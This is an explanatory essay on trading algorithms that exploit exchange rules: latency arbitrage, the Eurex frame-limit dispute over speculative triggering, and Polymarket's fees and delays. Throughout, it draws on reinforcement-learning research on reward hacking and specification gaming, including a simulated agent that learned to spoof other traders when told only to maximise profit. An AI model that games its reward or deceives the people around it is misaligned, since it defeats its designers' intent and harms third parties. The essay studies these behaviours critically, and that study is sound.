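# Trading algorithms that exploit market rules and glitches, and what they show about learned agents

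## How electronic markets work and what it means to exploit one

A trading algorithm is a computer program that decides when to buy and sell on a financial exchange, at what price and in what quantity. Many make money in ways that everyone involved expects. Others profit from a detail of the exchange's rules or systems that its designers overlooked or got wrong.

A dispute at Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, shows how small such a detail can be. Eurex limits each order-entry line to 30,000 Ethernet frames (the standard units of data on a network) per second. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, complained that rivals were gaining a few nanoseconds in the race to trade by sending millions of deliberately incomplete fragments, which the exchange did not count as frames. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, Eurex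 replied that the limit did not cover these fragments because bytes that come before a frame are not a frame. Eurex (2025) later announced that it would count such fragments too from April 2026.

To judge whether the rivals did anything wrong, one has to know what they were racing towards.

### The limit order book

Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, estimated that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers by means of a limit order book. A limit order is a commitment to buy up to some number of shares at no more than a stated price, or to sell them at no less than a stated price. If somebody has already offered acceptable terms on the other side, the order trades at once. If not, it waits. The limit order book is the exchange's list of waiting orders, ranked by price and then by arrival time. Here is a small invented one:

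| Side | Place in queue | Price | Shares | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1 | €10.02 | 100 | 10:00:01 |
| Sell | 2 | €10.02 | 300 | 10:00:04 |
| Sell | 3 | €10.03 | 200 | 10:00:02 |
| Sell | 4 | €10.04 | 500 | 10:00:00 |
| Buy | 1 | €10.00 | 200 | 10:00:03 |
| Buy | 2 | €10.00 | 400 | 10:00:05 |
| Buy | 3 | €9.99 | 600 | 10:00:01 |

The highest price any buyer offers, €10.00, is the bid. The lowest price any seller will accept, €10.02, is the ask. The gap between them, two cents, is the spread. The price halfway between them, €10.01, is the mid price, which traders often treat as the share's current value.

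Now someone sends an order to buy 700 shares at up to €10.03. It trades with the 100 shares at the head of the sell queue, then with the 300 behind them, all at €10.02, and then with the 200 at €10.03. The next seller wants €10.04, which is over the limit, so the last 100 shares go into the book as a waiting buy order at €10.03. Each trade takes place at the price of the order that was already waiting, so the buyer gets the first 400 shares for less than the limit and pays €6,014 for the 600 shares. Afterwards the bid is €10.03, the ask is €10.04 and the mid price is €10.035. The order's price impact is the resulting rise in the mid price, which here is two and a half cents without any news about the company.

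*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) works through the same exercise on a real snapshot of Microsoft's book, where the spread was 0.7 cents. It adds that the owner of a waiting order can cancel it any time before it trades, so any offer in the book may vanish. The book is also anonymous on many exchanges. Under Eurex's *Matching principles*, a trader never learns who was on the other side of a trade. Traders can see an offer to buy 400 shares, but they have to guess who placed it and whether it is sincere.

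Suppose one firm placed both the 300-share sell order at €10.02 and the 400-share buy order at €10.00. That firm is acting as a market maker, which continuously offers both to buy and to sell and profits from the difference between its two prices. If it buys 300 shares at €10.00 and sells them at €10.02, it earns €6. This gives other traders someone to trade with, but the firm takes on two risks, which Gould and colleagues describe. It may get stuck with shares it does not want, and it may keep trading with people who know more than it does. Human dealers used to do this work. Aldridge (2026) reports in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that by the late 2000s high-frequency trading firms, whose programs send and cancel orders in fractions of a second, had taken it over on most venues.

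When sellers quote the same price, ranking by arrival time decides who gets to trade. Suppose an order arrives to buy 200 shares at €10.02. Under price-time priority, the earlier seller sells all 100 shares and the later one sells 100 out of 300. A third seller who arrived after them at that price would sell nothing. Eurex also describes a different rule, pro-rata allocation, which divides the incoming order in proportion to the size of each seller's order, so the two sellers would get 50 and 150. Traders therefore gain from being early under price-time priority and from posting big orders, possibly bigger than they really want to trade, under pro-rata allocation. Changing this one rule changes which strategy is profitable, and a trader who cares only about profit will switch to that strategy.

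The program that does this ranking and pairing is called the matching engine. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) explains that at Eurex an order gets its place in the queue when the matching engine reads it, so its place depends on when it arrives, not when the trader sent it. Firms therefore put their own computers in the building that houses the exchange's system, a practice called co-location. A message sent from there takes about 2 microseconds (millionths of a second) to arrive, compared with at least 50 over the exchange's other networks. To keep the contest fair, Deutsche Börse equalizes the lengths of the cables inside the building to within 35 centimetres, a difference of 1.75 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In the most active products, around ten firms respond to new market data in under 2,830 nanoseconds, and the exchange's own equipment accounts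 for at least 2,787 of those. That leaves about 40 nanoseconds for the firms to compete over. Global Trading reported that Mosaic put its rivals' head start at 3.2 nanoseconds, less than a tenth of that.

### Reward and the gaming of specifications

Much of the vocabulary for unintended strategies comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The environment is everything the agent acts upon, which for a trading agent means the order book, the matching engine, the fees and the other traders. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts it to increase total reward over time.

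Somebody has to write the reward down, and it is easy to write down the wrong thing. A natural choice for a trading agent is the change, from one step to the next, in

cash + (shares held × mid price).

With this reward, the agent that placed the 700-share order above has spent €6,014 and holds 600 shares, which count as €6,021 at the new mid price of €10.035. It collects a reward of €7, but only because its own order raised the mid price. If it cancels its leftover bid and immediately sells the 600 shares to the best remaining buyers at €10.00, it loses €14. Cancelling the bid alone lowers the mid price to €10.02 and turns the €7 gain into a €2 loss. An agent trained on this reward could learn to push prices up and leave bids standing without ever making its owner any money.

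Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without bringing about the intended result (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. When a trained agent does this, researchers also call it reward hacking, though usage varies a little. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what happens during training and "specification gaming" for the behaviour of a finished system in use. Either way, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the policy optimizes the reward that somebody programmed, and the designer's intention affects the policy only through that reward.

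Agents can exploit a badly chosen reward or a weakness in their environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with the video game StarCraft II in which agents did both. The agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back, so they repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the enemy off. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Equivalents of both exploits occur in real markets.

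An exploit is a strategy that earns reward by using a feature of the environment in a way the environment's designers did not intend. The strategy does not have to come from a learning agent, since a person who reads the rulebook closely can write a short program to exploit the exchange.

### Exploits, violations of law and malfunctions

An exploit under that definition isn't necessarily illegal. Before its rules changed, Eurex let firms send custom signal patterns to save time, under certain conditions, and set no limit on them. Global Trading reported in early 2026 that other exchanges had moved to ban them explicitly, so the same technique can be allowed in Frankfurt and forbidden in New York. A trader can also break the law without exploiting any feature of the market. For example, someone who buys shares on a stolen tip about a merger sends an ordinary order, which the matching engine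 handles as designed.

Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. It is illegal in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. Exchanges allow cancellation so that, for example, market makers can withdraw outdated prices that could cause them heavy losses. Spoofers exploit this freedom for a purpose exchanges did not intend.

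A trading program malfunctions when it fails to do what its owner intended, at the owner's expense. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost heavily when faulty software sent out orders the firm had never meant to place. Knight exploited no one, though Eurex's *Trading Safeguards* (2021) lists the episode among its reasons for building protections against trading errors. Traders on the other side of a malfunction may profit greatly, but whether they are exploiting anything is a separate question.

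Exploits are harder to distinguish from malfunctions once agents learn. The agent with the badly written reward is exploiting the accounting rule, since its code has no bugs and its training worked. To its owner, though, it seems to be malfunctioning, because it buys and the price rises but the owner never receives the money.

### Where a strategy comes from

In most of the documented cases from real markets, a person noticed, for example, that a price was slow to update or that a counter missed certain messages, and wrote a program to take advantage. The program could act faster and for longer than a person, but the person had the idea and usually knew that the designers intended something else.

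A programmer can also find a strategy by search, leaving some part of it open, such as how large a price gap should trigger a purchase, and having a computer try thousands of settings and keep the most profitable. If enough is left open, the result may surprise the programmer. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites work by Mizuta from 2020 in which a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies its best candidates and keeps the improvements, arrived at a pump-and-dump in an artificial market with simulated trend-following traders. The strategy's buying pushed the price up, the trend-followers bought because it was rising, and the strategy sold at the higher price.

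An agent may also learn the strategy from reward, without anyone outlining it first. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in ABIDES, a program that simulates an exchange and its traders. In the experiment, a reinforcement learner instructed only to make a profit began spoofing, provided it could place and cancel limit orders.

Nearly all the evidence for this last route comes from simulation, where the traders a spoofer deceives are also programs, often with simple, fixed habits. An agent that learns to fool them shows that deception earns reward in the simulation and that the learning method can discover it. The same agent might not fool the firms that trade on a live exchange, which adapt and have seen spoofing before. The shortage of public cases from real markets is only weak evidence that learned exploits are absent from them, because trading firms keep their methods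 secret and an order doesn't indicate whether a person, a search or a learning process devised the strategy behind it.

### Whose objective fails

In the best-known example of reward hacking, researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a good score meant a good race. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, crashing and catching fire. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players did, so the score was not a reliable measure of how well it raced.

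Trading is different because profit is essentially what the owner of a trading algorithm wants. Mistakes like the mid-price reward do occur, but firms have every reason to correct them because they lose money from them. When an algorithm makes real profit from a loophole, however, its owner gets the intended result. The harm usually falls on someone else, such as an exchange whose limit no longer works, a regulator whose rule no longer serves its purpose, or another trader who has been selling too cheaply.

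Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the upturned Lego block to Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. They say there is no objective way to tell the two apart, and that the difference depends on whether the specification captured what the designer wanted. A market has several designers, so the same new strategy can be an ingenious solution under the trading firm's objective and an exploit under the exchange's.

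The exchange's intent is not always clear, either. The Deutsche Börse presentation that describes the equalized cables also has a chapter of advice on how to be fast, down to the choice of network card. An exchange that sells space in its building and advises customers on speed should expect them to trade on speed, though the slower traders on the other side may object.

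## Profiting from outdated prices: latency arbitrage

If news raises the value of a share, a market maker's waiting offer to sell it becomes too cheap. Anyone whose order reaches the matching engine before the market maker's cancellation can buy at the old price. Traders call the outdated offer a "stale quote" and call taking it "sniping". Latency arbitrage is the business of sniping stale quotes using public news.

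### How a price move in one market leaves stale quotes in another

The best-known example involves two ways of investing in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract traded in Chicago, which is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The other is SPY, a fund that holds the companies' shares and trades like a share on exchanges in and around New York. Both follow the same index, so their prices should move together.

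Suppose a large purchase in Chicago pushes the futures price up. SPY is now worth more too, but market makers' offers to sell it in New York are still at the old price. When the new futures price reaches New York, the market makers send messages to cancel those offers and post higher ones. Other firms, called snipers, receive the new price at the same time and send orders to buy at the old one. The matching engine processes these messages one at a time. If a sniper's order is processed before the market maker's cancellation, the sniper buys SPY for less than it is worth and the market maker bears the loss.

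A big enough move in Chicago starts races like this around the world, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Firms race for stale quotes in other index funds, foreign index futures and anything else whose price follows the S&P 500 closely. The simplest case is a single share that trades in many places. The United States has 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other trading venues, so a price change on one can leave stale quotes on all the others.

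Someone profits even if all the firms get the news at the same instant and own identical equipment, because the matching engine still has to process one message first. This is odd in economic theory. Budish (2023) explains in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* that economists expect traders to make money from knowing something that others don't, while public news is supposed to get into prices for free.

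Aquilina and colleagues trace the problem to rules that exchanges inherited from human trading. Two brokers who shouted a microsecond apart on a trading floor were effectively tied, but a computer applies "first come, first served" to the smallest time difference it can measure.

### A model of the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, modelled an idealized market in which everyone can see the true value of a share at every moment. Ordinary investors with no special knowledge arrive at random to buy or sell. N equally fast trading firms are always present, and holding shares costs them nothing. In this model, sniping is the only reason competition among the firms doesn't shrink the spread to zero.

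One firm acts as market maker, and the other N − 1, the snipers, wait for its quotes to become outdated. When the asset's value jumps by more than half the spread, the market maker sends a message to cancel its outdated quote, and at the same moment every sniper sends an order to trade against it. Each message is equally likely to be processed first, so one of the snipers beats the market maker with probability (N − 1)/N.

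Let s be the spread, λ_invest the number of investors who arrive per minute, λ_jump the number of jumps per minute, and J the size of a jump. An investor who buys pays half the spread more than the share is worth, so the market maker earns λ_invest × s/2 per minute from investors. A successful sniper gains J − s/2. The total that sniping can yield per minute, which we can call the prize, is

prize = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E[J − s/2, given that J > s/2].

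The market maker expects to make λ_invest × s/2 − (N − 1)/N × prize, and each sniper expects to make prize/N. Since any firm can choose either job, the two must pay equally well in equilibrium. Setting them equal and moving the market maker's losses to the other side gives

λ_invest × s/2 = prize.

N has dropped out. However many firms compete, investors pay the whole prize through the spread.

Suppose that the share in the previous section's invented book, with a bid of €10.00 and an ask of €10.02, is worth €10.01. Everybody trades 100 shares at a time, five investors arrive each minute, and once a minute the value jumps by six cents, up or down. Each investor pays one cent per share over the true value, or €1, for a total of €5 a minute. When the value jumps to €10.07, whoever buys 100 shares at the stale price of €10.02 gains €5. Two cents is the equilibrium spread because the investors'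 payments each minute equal the gain from trading at the stale price.

With five firms, the market maker collects €5 a minute from investors and loses €5 in four races out of five, which leaves an average of €1. Each sniper wins one race in five, so it also averages €1. If the market maker halved the spread to attract business, it would collect only €2.50, while snipers would gain €5.50 per win. It would then lose €4.40 to them on average, so it would earn more by sniping.

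If all five firms bought equipment that was twice as fast, every number in the example would stay the same. But a firm that didn't upgrade would lose every race. As a market maker it would collect €5 a minute and lose €5 a minute, and as a sniper it would earn nothing. So each firm has to keep spending to keep its position, which Aldridge compares to a prisoner's dilemma. New firms enter until the cost of being fast uses up the profit. If speed costs a firm €1 a minute, the market supports five firms, which together spend the €5 that investors pay.

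The model proves that sniping alone can create a spread. It leaves out private information and the risk of holding shares, which also widen real spreads, so it does not show how much of a real spread comes from sniping.

### What happened as firms got faster

To test this against real prices, Budish and colleagues compared S&P 500 futures with SPY from 2005 to 2011, using millisecond data. Plotted over a day or an hour, the two prices look almost identical. Over a quarter of a second the relationship largely disappears, because one price has moved and the other hasn't yet. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per unit traded hardly changed. Competition ordinarily reduces the profit, but here it reduced the time a firm had to collect it, as the model predicts.

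This one trade was worth an estimated $75 million a year. As an example of what firms paid to compete for such sums, Budish cites Spread Networks, which invested $300 million in 2010 in a new cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13, but faster links soon made it obsolete.

The race has since moved inside the exchanges' buildings. Global Trading's *The need for speed* (2025) describes firms that run their trading logic on specialized chips, which respond in tens of nanoseconds, and quotes a supplier who says the fastest take nine nanoseconds. The magazine also analysed 2.3 billion orders for futures on the DAX, the German stock index. The proportion that traders modified within a millisecond rose from 11 percent in 2019 to over 17 percent in 2024. Traders modify orders for many reasons, so this increase reflects the general pace of trading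 more than sniping.

### Counting the races in London

The $75 million figure covers one pair of products out of hundreds. Economists couldn't add up the rest from the usual data, which don't show which trades were part of a race. These data record every event that changed the limit order book. If a sniper takes a stale quote, the record shows a trade that looks just like a pension fund's purchase. The evidence of a race is in the messages that failed. Losing snipers typically send orders that the exchange cancels if they can't trade immediately, and a slow market maker gets a reply that it is too late to cancel. None of these messages changes the book, so they don't appear in the record.

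But the exchange keeps them. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, and the researchers used a legal power to request the full message traffic from the London Stock Exchange. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* uses a sample of 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, covering the 350 largest British companies. The exchange timestamped each message to the microsecond at the outer edge of its system, so the researchers could see who arrived first as well as who won. To value a race, they compared the price at which the winner traded with the market price shortly afterwards.

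Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner arrived slightly later, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races accounted for 22 percent of trading volume in these shares. That figure rises to 44 percent if messages up to 3 milliseconds apart can count as a race.

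A typical race was worth around £2, and one at the 90th percentile about £7. In a fifth of races the winner was losing money one second later, so real sniping is riskier than in the model. Six firms accounted for 82 percent of race wins and 87 percent of race losses. They did about 80 percent of the taking in races but had posted only 42 percent of the quotes taken, so much of the money went from slower firms to the fastest six.

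Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading, or £42 for every £1 million traded. They came to £53 for every £1 million traded outside races. Investors in the sample paid an average effective spread (the cost of trading immediately, relative to the mid price) of just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that eliminating latency arbitrage would make trading 17 percent cheaper, and that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

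The counts of races are reliable because they come from a complete record. The 17 percent estimate is less certain, because it assumes that market makers would pass all their savings on to investors. The $5 billion figure is an extrapolation from nine weeks of data on one exchange. Still, the data refute a lobbyist for high-frequency traders, quoted by Aquilina and colleagues, who called widespread latency arbitrage a myth.

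### The case for fast traders

Fast firms do more than snipe, and several studies find that markets work better with them. Hendershott and colleagues (2011), cited in Aldridge's survey, found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Brogaard and colleagues (2014), also cited there, found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, high-frequency traders also make prices steadier. During the American ban on short selling financial stocks in 2008, the stocks that lost the most high-frequency trading had the largest increases in volatility. This suggests that high-frequency trading steadies prices, though the traders may also have withdrawn from the stocks that were becoming most volatile anyway. Even so, according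 to the same commentary, the race for speed keeps spreads wider than they could be.

These findings are compatible with the London ones, because computers can make markets more cheaply than people did even while snipers take some of the saving. Aquilina and colleagues agree that automation made trading cheaper, but note that most of the improvement seems to have come in the 1990s and early to mid 2000s, before firms competed over microseconds.

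Sniping corrects a stale price, which is useful, but the market maker was already trying to correct it. In a typical race, the price would have been right a few microseconds later without the sniper. I find it hard to think of an investor who would benefit from the earlier correction.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange treats the orders that arrive during each interval as simultaneous and executes them at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker's offer at €10.02 is stale because the share is now worth €10.07. The market maker usually has time to cancel before the auction. If the jump comes too late for that, all four snipers are in the same auction, where being first doesn't help. They outbid each other until the price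 is close to €10.07, so the market maker sells for roughly what the share is worth.

The closest thing to a test of batch auctions comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange ran auctions at short intervals until it switched to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge cites Lee and colleagues (2026), who found that small and medium-sized stocks became easier to trade after the switch and their prices became more efficient, while the efficiency of large stocks' prices changed little. This counts against batch auctions, but there are two caveats. Taiwan's interval, shortened to five seconds by 2014, was still fifty times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest. Lee and colleagues also found that faster traders captured more of the gains from continuous trading, while individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

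European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous markets. According to Aldridge, the European Securities and Markets Authority reported in 2019 that 99.9 percent of orders in these auctions were tied to reference prices from elsewhere. The auctions mostly take their prices from the continuous markets they were meant to improve on, so we can't use them to judge how well auctions would work as a replacement.

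A speed bump, which is a short deliberate delay, is a smaller change. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. This protects orders whose prices IEX updates automatically, because the exchange can change them while a sniper's order is still waiting. It doesn't help a market maker's cancellation overtake a sniper's order, because both are delayed equally.

Some newer venues delay only takers, who trade against waiting orders, so that the makers who posted those orders can react first. The crypto exchange Kraken calls this *Maker Protection* on some of its derivatives markets, and extended it to 51 more in October (Kraken, 2026). In the model, a delay longer than the time a market maker needs to cancel would eliminate sniping. But it also makes quotes less dependable, because a market maker can withdraw an offer while an ordinary investor's order is delayed.

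*Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that Crypto.com makes customers who bet on sports wait three seconds but exempts its market makers, which are often professional firms. The delay protects market makers from people who see a goal before they do. If market makers may also take other people's offers, the exemption gives them a three-second head start in sniping outdated ones.

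### Prediction markets

Polymarket, where people bet on future events, has had to deal with a much slower form of latency arbitrage. Its contracts pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a 50 percent chance. Some contracts are bets on whether the price of bitcoin or another cryptocurrency will rise over the next 5 or 15 minutes. When bitcoin jumps on the big crypto exchanges, the offers on Polymarket are out of date until the traders who posted them update them.

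Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* describes bots that watched for this lag and traded when the odds were near 50–50. An analysis on Dune, a site for blockchain data, covered a month in February and March 2026 and classed accounts as automated by how often and at what hours they traded. These accounts made up more than half of the volume in the 5- and 15-minute markets, and their share was larger in shorter markets. Not all of their trading was sniping.

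Polymarket's first response, in January 2026, was a fee for takers in its 15-minute crypto markets, which until then had been free. By autumn, Polymarket was calculating the fee as

number of contracts × rate × p × (1 − p),

where p is the price and the rate for crypto was 0.07. On 100 contracts at 50 cents this comes to $1.75, so a sniper makes money only if the contracts are really worth more than 51.75 cents each. At 90 cents the fee is $0.63. The formula charges most in the middle of the range, where a small move in bitcoin changes the odds the most and where the bots preferred to trade. Unfortunately, someone placing a bet by hand pays the same fee as a bot. In November Polymarket lowered its highest rate to 0.05, which reduces the $1.75 to at most $1.25.

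Polymarket has also tried delaying takers, and has changed the length of the delay several times. A report reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC says that traders noticed early in 2026 that a 500-millisecond delay had quietly disappeared. By June there was a 250-millisecond delay, which Polymarket cut to 50 milliseconds on August 17 and raised to 150 on September 4. It is hard to judge from this whether the delays worked, because Polymarket was also changing how it settled these contracts during August.

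The delay also created a new exploit, because until June a taker could cancel an order while it was waiting. A bot could send an order, watch the price of bitcoin for a quarter of a second, and cancel if the trade no longer looked good. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that bots were probing the market this way, and that from June 5 Polymarket refused to cancel orders during the delay. Polymarket also set aside the money for each waiting order, so that traders couldn't escape the trade by spending it elsewhere.

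A delay helps only those market makers who can cancel before it ends, and on Polymarket they can't always do so. EconoTimes' *Polymarket's Nex Logs 3.76-Millisecond P99 Order Latency in Tests* (2026) reports that the slowest one percent of cancellations on the existing system took about 628 milliseconds or more, longer than any of these delays in the crypto markets. In tests of a new matching engine, which the company hoped to launch in mid-December, that threshold was 3.2 milliseconds.

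## Using exchange rules and limits against their purpose

Before traders turned Polymarket's delay, a safeguard, to their own use, they had done the same on older exchanges with limits on network traffic, rules about which prices an exchange may display, and payments for posting orders. The most technical case is the dispute over Eurex's limit of 30,000 frames per second, which began with an odd way of sending orders.

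### Starting an order before the news has arrived

Eurex's fastest lines carry 10 gigabits per second, so each byte takes 0.8 nanoseconds to arrive. A market data message is long enough that a fast firm can act on its beginning before the end has come in. Deutsche Börse lists the useful parts in order of arrival:

1. The preamble, a fixed pattern that precedes every frame, reveals only that a message is coming.
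2. The destination address identifies the data stream.
3. The length suggests whether the message reports a trade or just a new order.
4. The price and quantity come last, up to 100 nanoseconds after the start.

Speculative triggering means starting to send an order before the price arrives. The order leaves byte by byte, so the firm's chip can keep reading the market data and decide on the later bytes after it has sent the earlier ones.

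Eurex's network switches merge many firms' lines into one line towards the matching engine. They start forwarding a message before all of it has arrived, so the first bytes to arrive reserve a place on the shared line. A firm can profit by sending the start of a message to reserve that place before it knows whether it wants to trade.

Often a firm has already sent part of an order message when it finds that it doesn't want the order. Before 2020, the message went to the trading system however the firm completed it. According to Deutsche Börse (2021), these messages burdened the system, and more and more of them ended up as orders in the book. Eurex adjusted its fees for excessive use several times, but each change helped only for a while.

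In July 2020 Eurex made it easier for firms to abandon an order they have started to send. It set aside a range of network addresses, the discard range, and its switches throw away anything sent there. It also put flags near the start of its market data to mark the messages most likely to interest fast traders, such as reports of trades. In the standard layout of these messages, the flag has arrived after about 19 nanoseconds, while the destination address of an outgoing order leaves about 30 nanoseconds after the order's first byte. Even a firm that starts its order the instant the market data starts to arrive therefore has about 11 nanoseconds to read the flag and redirect the order to the discard range.

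Far fewer messages reached the matching engines after that. But the number of discarded messages has kept rising, which is not surprising, since a firm now loses very little by making a false start. The limit on frames is the remaining restraint.

### A limit that counted frames

Frames sent to the discard range count towards both the limit per second and a limit of 600,000 per minute. Eurex (2024) raised the limit per second from 25,000 to 30,000 that March to give traders more room. The limits are meant to keep the network stable, but they also restrict the number of false starts. At 30,000 per second, a firm can start a frame every 33,000 nanoseconds on average, and it reaches the limit per minute after 20 seconds.

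Mosaic alleges that some rivals avoided the ration by sending only the beginnings of frames. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* describes the technique. Eight bytes, consisting of a preamble and a start marker, precede every frame. A firm repeatedly sends these openings with no frame behind them, so a frame counter misses them. If market data arrive while an opening is being sent, the firm's chip attaches an order to it, so the order's first byte has left before the data arrived. If nothing useful arrives, the firm abandons the opening and sends another.

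The largest gain that Mosaic reported from its laboratory tests was 6.4 nanoseconds, the time it takes to send eight bytes. Its better-known figure is 3.2 nanoseconds. Either gain would probably be enough to win a race. When two messages reach one of Eurex's switches almost together, the later one sometimes comes out first, but Deutsche Börse did not observe this when they were more than 3 nanoseconds apart.

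The technique needs many openings. Suppose the timing is random and an opening helps only if the news arrives during its 6.4 nanoseconds. At 30,000 openings per second, the chance that the news arrives during one is about one in 5,000. At ten million per second, it is about one in 16, and using three lines with staggered openings raises it to almost one in five. The ten million figure is hypothetical, but Mosaic says its rivals sent millions per second over three lines.

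### Mosaic's evidence and Eurex's answer

Mosaic became suspicious because of data that Deutsche Börse had released. Celent's *Déjà Queue*, a commentary by an analyst at a research firm, recounts that the fastest reaction times had fallen from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years, and that some were below zero. Taken literally, a negative time means that a firm reacted to an event before it happened. Stefan Schlamp, Eurex's head of quantitative analytics, replied that differences in cable length, random noise and rounding can all produce negative values. His explanation is plausible for values just below zero, since the cables alone may account for 1.75 nanoseconds, but it would be a poor one for values of minus five or six.

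Mosaic then tried the technique over ten trading sessions in April and May 2024. Global Trading reported Mosaic's claim that its orders were first into the book for DAX futures 28 percent of the time, up from 7 percent. From this, Mosaic extrapolated a loss of €75 million a year. The figure later rose to as much as €100 million, and it isn't always clear whether this refers to Mosaic's own lost revenue or the losses of everyone who didn't use the technique.

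These are one party's numbers from a short test, and that party says its rivals' conduct nearly made it insolvent. If the numbers are right, the technique works, but they don't show which rivals used it or how often, and the loss estimate depends on both.

Eurex rejects the allegations. It says that it monitors the network continuously and has found no irregular activity, and that what it calls "advanced speculative triggering" is permitted and accounts for a minor share of trading. Jonas Ullmann, its chief operating officer, told Global Trading that Mosaic was wrong to claim it had slipped corrupted data past the exchange's monitoring. Part of the disagreement is over names. Mosaic also used to call the practice advanced speculative triggering, but renamed it "corrupted speculative triggering" during the dispute. Eurex denies that the corrupted kind exists and defends the advanced kind,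 but both sides may be talking about the same fragments.

Vincent Akkermans, a former developer at the trading firm Optiver who worked with pioneers of speculative triggering, was inclined to believe Eurex. He thought an exchange would notice a flood of invalid traffic. He also recalled that his colleagues knew they could make a message invalid at the last moment, but considered this against the rules and meant to send only valid messages. But he left Optiver in 2018, and Mosaic dates the losses from 2022.

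No court has decided whether the fragments broke Eurex's rules. Mosaic wanted the exchange supervisor of the state of Hesse to intervene, and went to court when it didn't. In December 2024 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that Mosaic had no standing, because the supervisor acts only in the public interest and not for individual firms. In February 2025 Mosaic complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority, which acknowledged receipt.

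Eurex says the limit is meant to protect the stability of its network. The fragments may do little harm to that stability if, as Eurex also says, its switches discard them before they reach the trading system. Mosaic's complaint is instead about fairness, because firms that sent only complete frames had to ration their false starts while their rivals did not.

Eurex's network guide also required firms to use network protocols in an orderly fashion and not to send corrupted frames. Mosaic obtained an expert opinion from a testing laboratory at the University of New Hampshire that the fragments did not comply with the Ethernet standard. Eurex's literal reading has the awkward result that a fragment too incomplete to count as a frame is presumably also too incomplete to count as a corrupted frame, so fewer rules apply to worse messages. The requirement of orderly use is harder to get around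 this way.

### From frames to packets

Eurex acknowledged in its December 2025 circular that it had set no specific limit for custom signal patterns, which confirmed an important part of what Mosaic had said. The rules therefore had a gap, regardless of how firms used it.

On 20 April 2026, Eurex replaced the frame limit with a packet limit. Its monitoring equipment now counts every signal that marks the start of a transmission, whether or not a complete packet follows. Eurex kept the thresholds the same and attributed the change to new features in the equipment. Mosaic said it had already given regulators a way to count the fragments with the old equipment. If that is true, Eurex could have closed the gap earlier.

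Eurex also forbade sending packets in any way intended to bypass the limits. This rule covers tricks that the new counter might miss, but to enforce it, Eurex would have to show what the sender intended.

Market participants told Global Trading that the change amounted to a ban, but a Eurex spokesman said it did not prohibit advanced speculative triggering. Both can be right, because a firm may still send openings without frames, but if it can send only 30,000 per second, one will almost never be under way at the right moment.

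Global Trading's sources expected reaction times after 20 April to show whether the practice had stopped. If fragments caused the negative reaction times, most of those should have disappeared. Eurex's *Publication of T7 Release 14.1 Documentation* (2026) announced the revised network guide a week before the change, but neither Eurex nor Mosaic appears to have published a comparison of reaction times before and after the change. It is therefore still unclear whether the fastest firms became slower.

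Global Trading reported in January 2026 that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was taking a stricter approach than Eurex. By late February, it reported, both NYSE and HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange, had clarified that they ban corrupted speculative triggering. Cboe, another American exchange group, followed with its own rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended in March.

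In January, the American options exchange group MIAX (2026) sent its members unusually specific guidance. Every network frame ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the frame's contents that lets the receiver detect damage. A firm that changes its mind while sending an order can corrupt the checksum so that the receiver discards the order. MIAX prohibits this, along with intentionally splitting one message into two or more packets, which could let a firm send the first part early and decide on the rest later. Both bans name a technique instead of setting a numerical limit, so a firm gains nothing by arguing about what counts as a frame.

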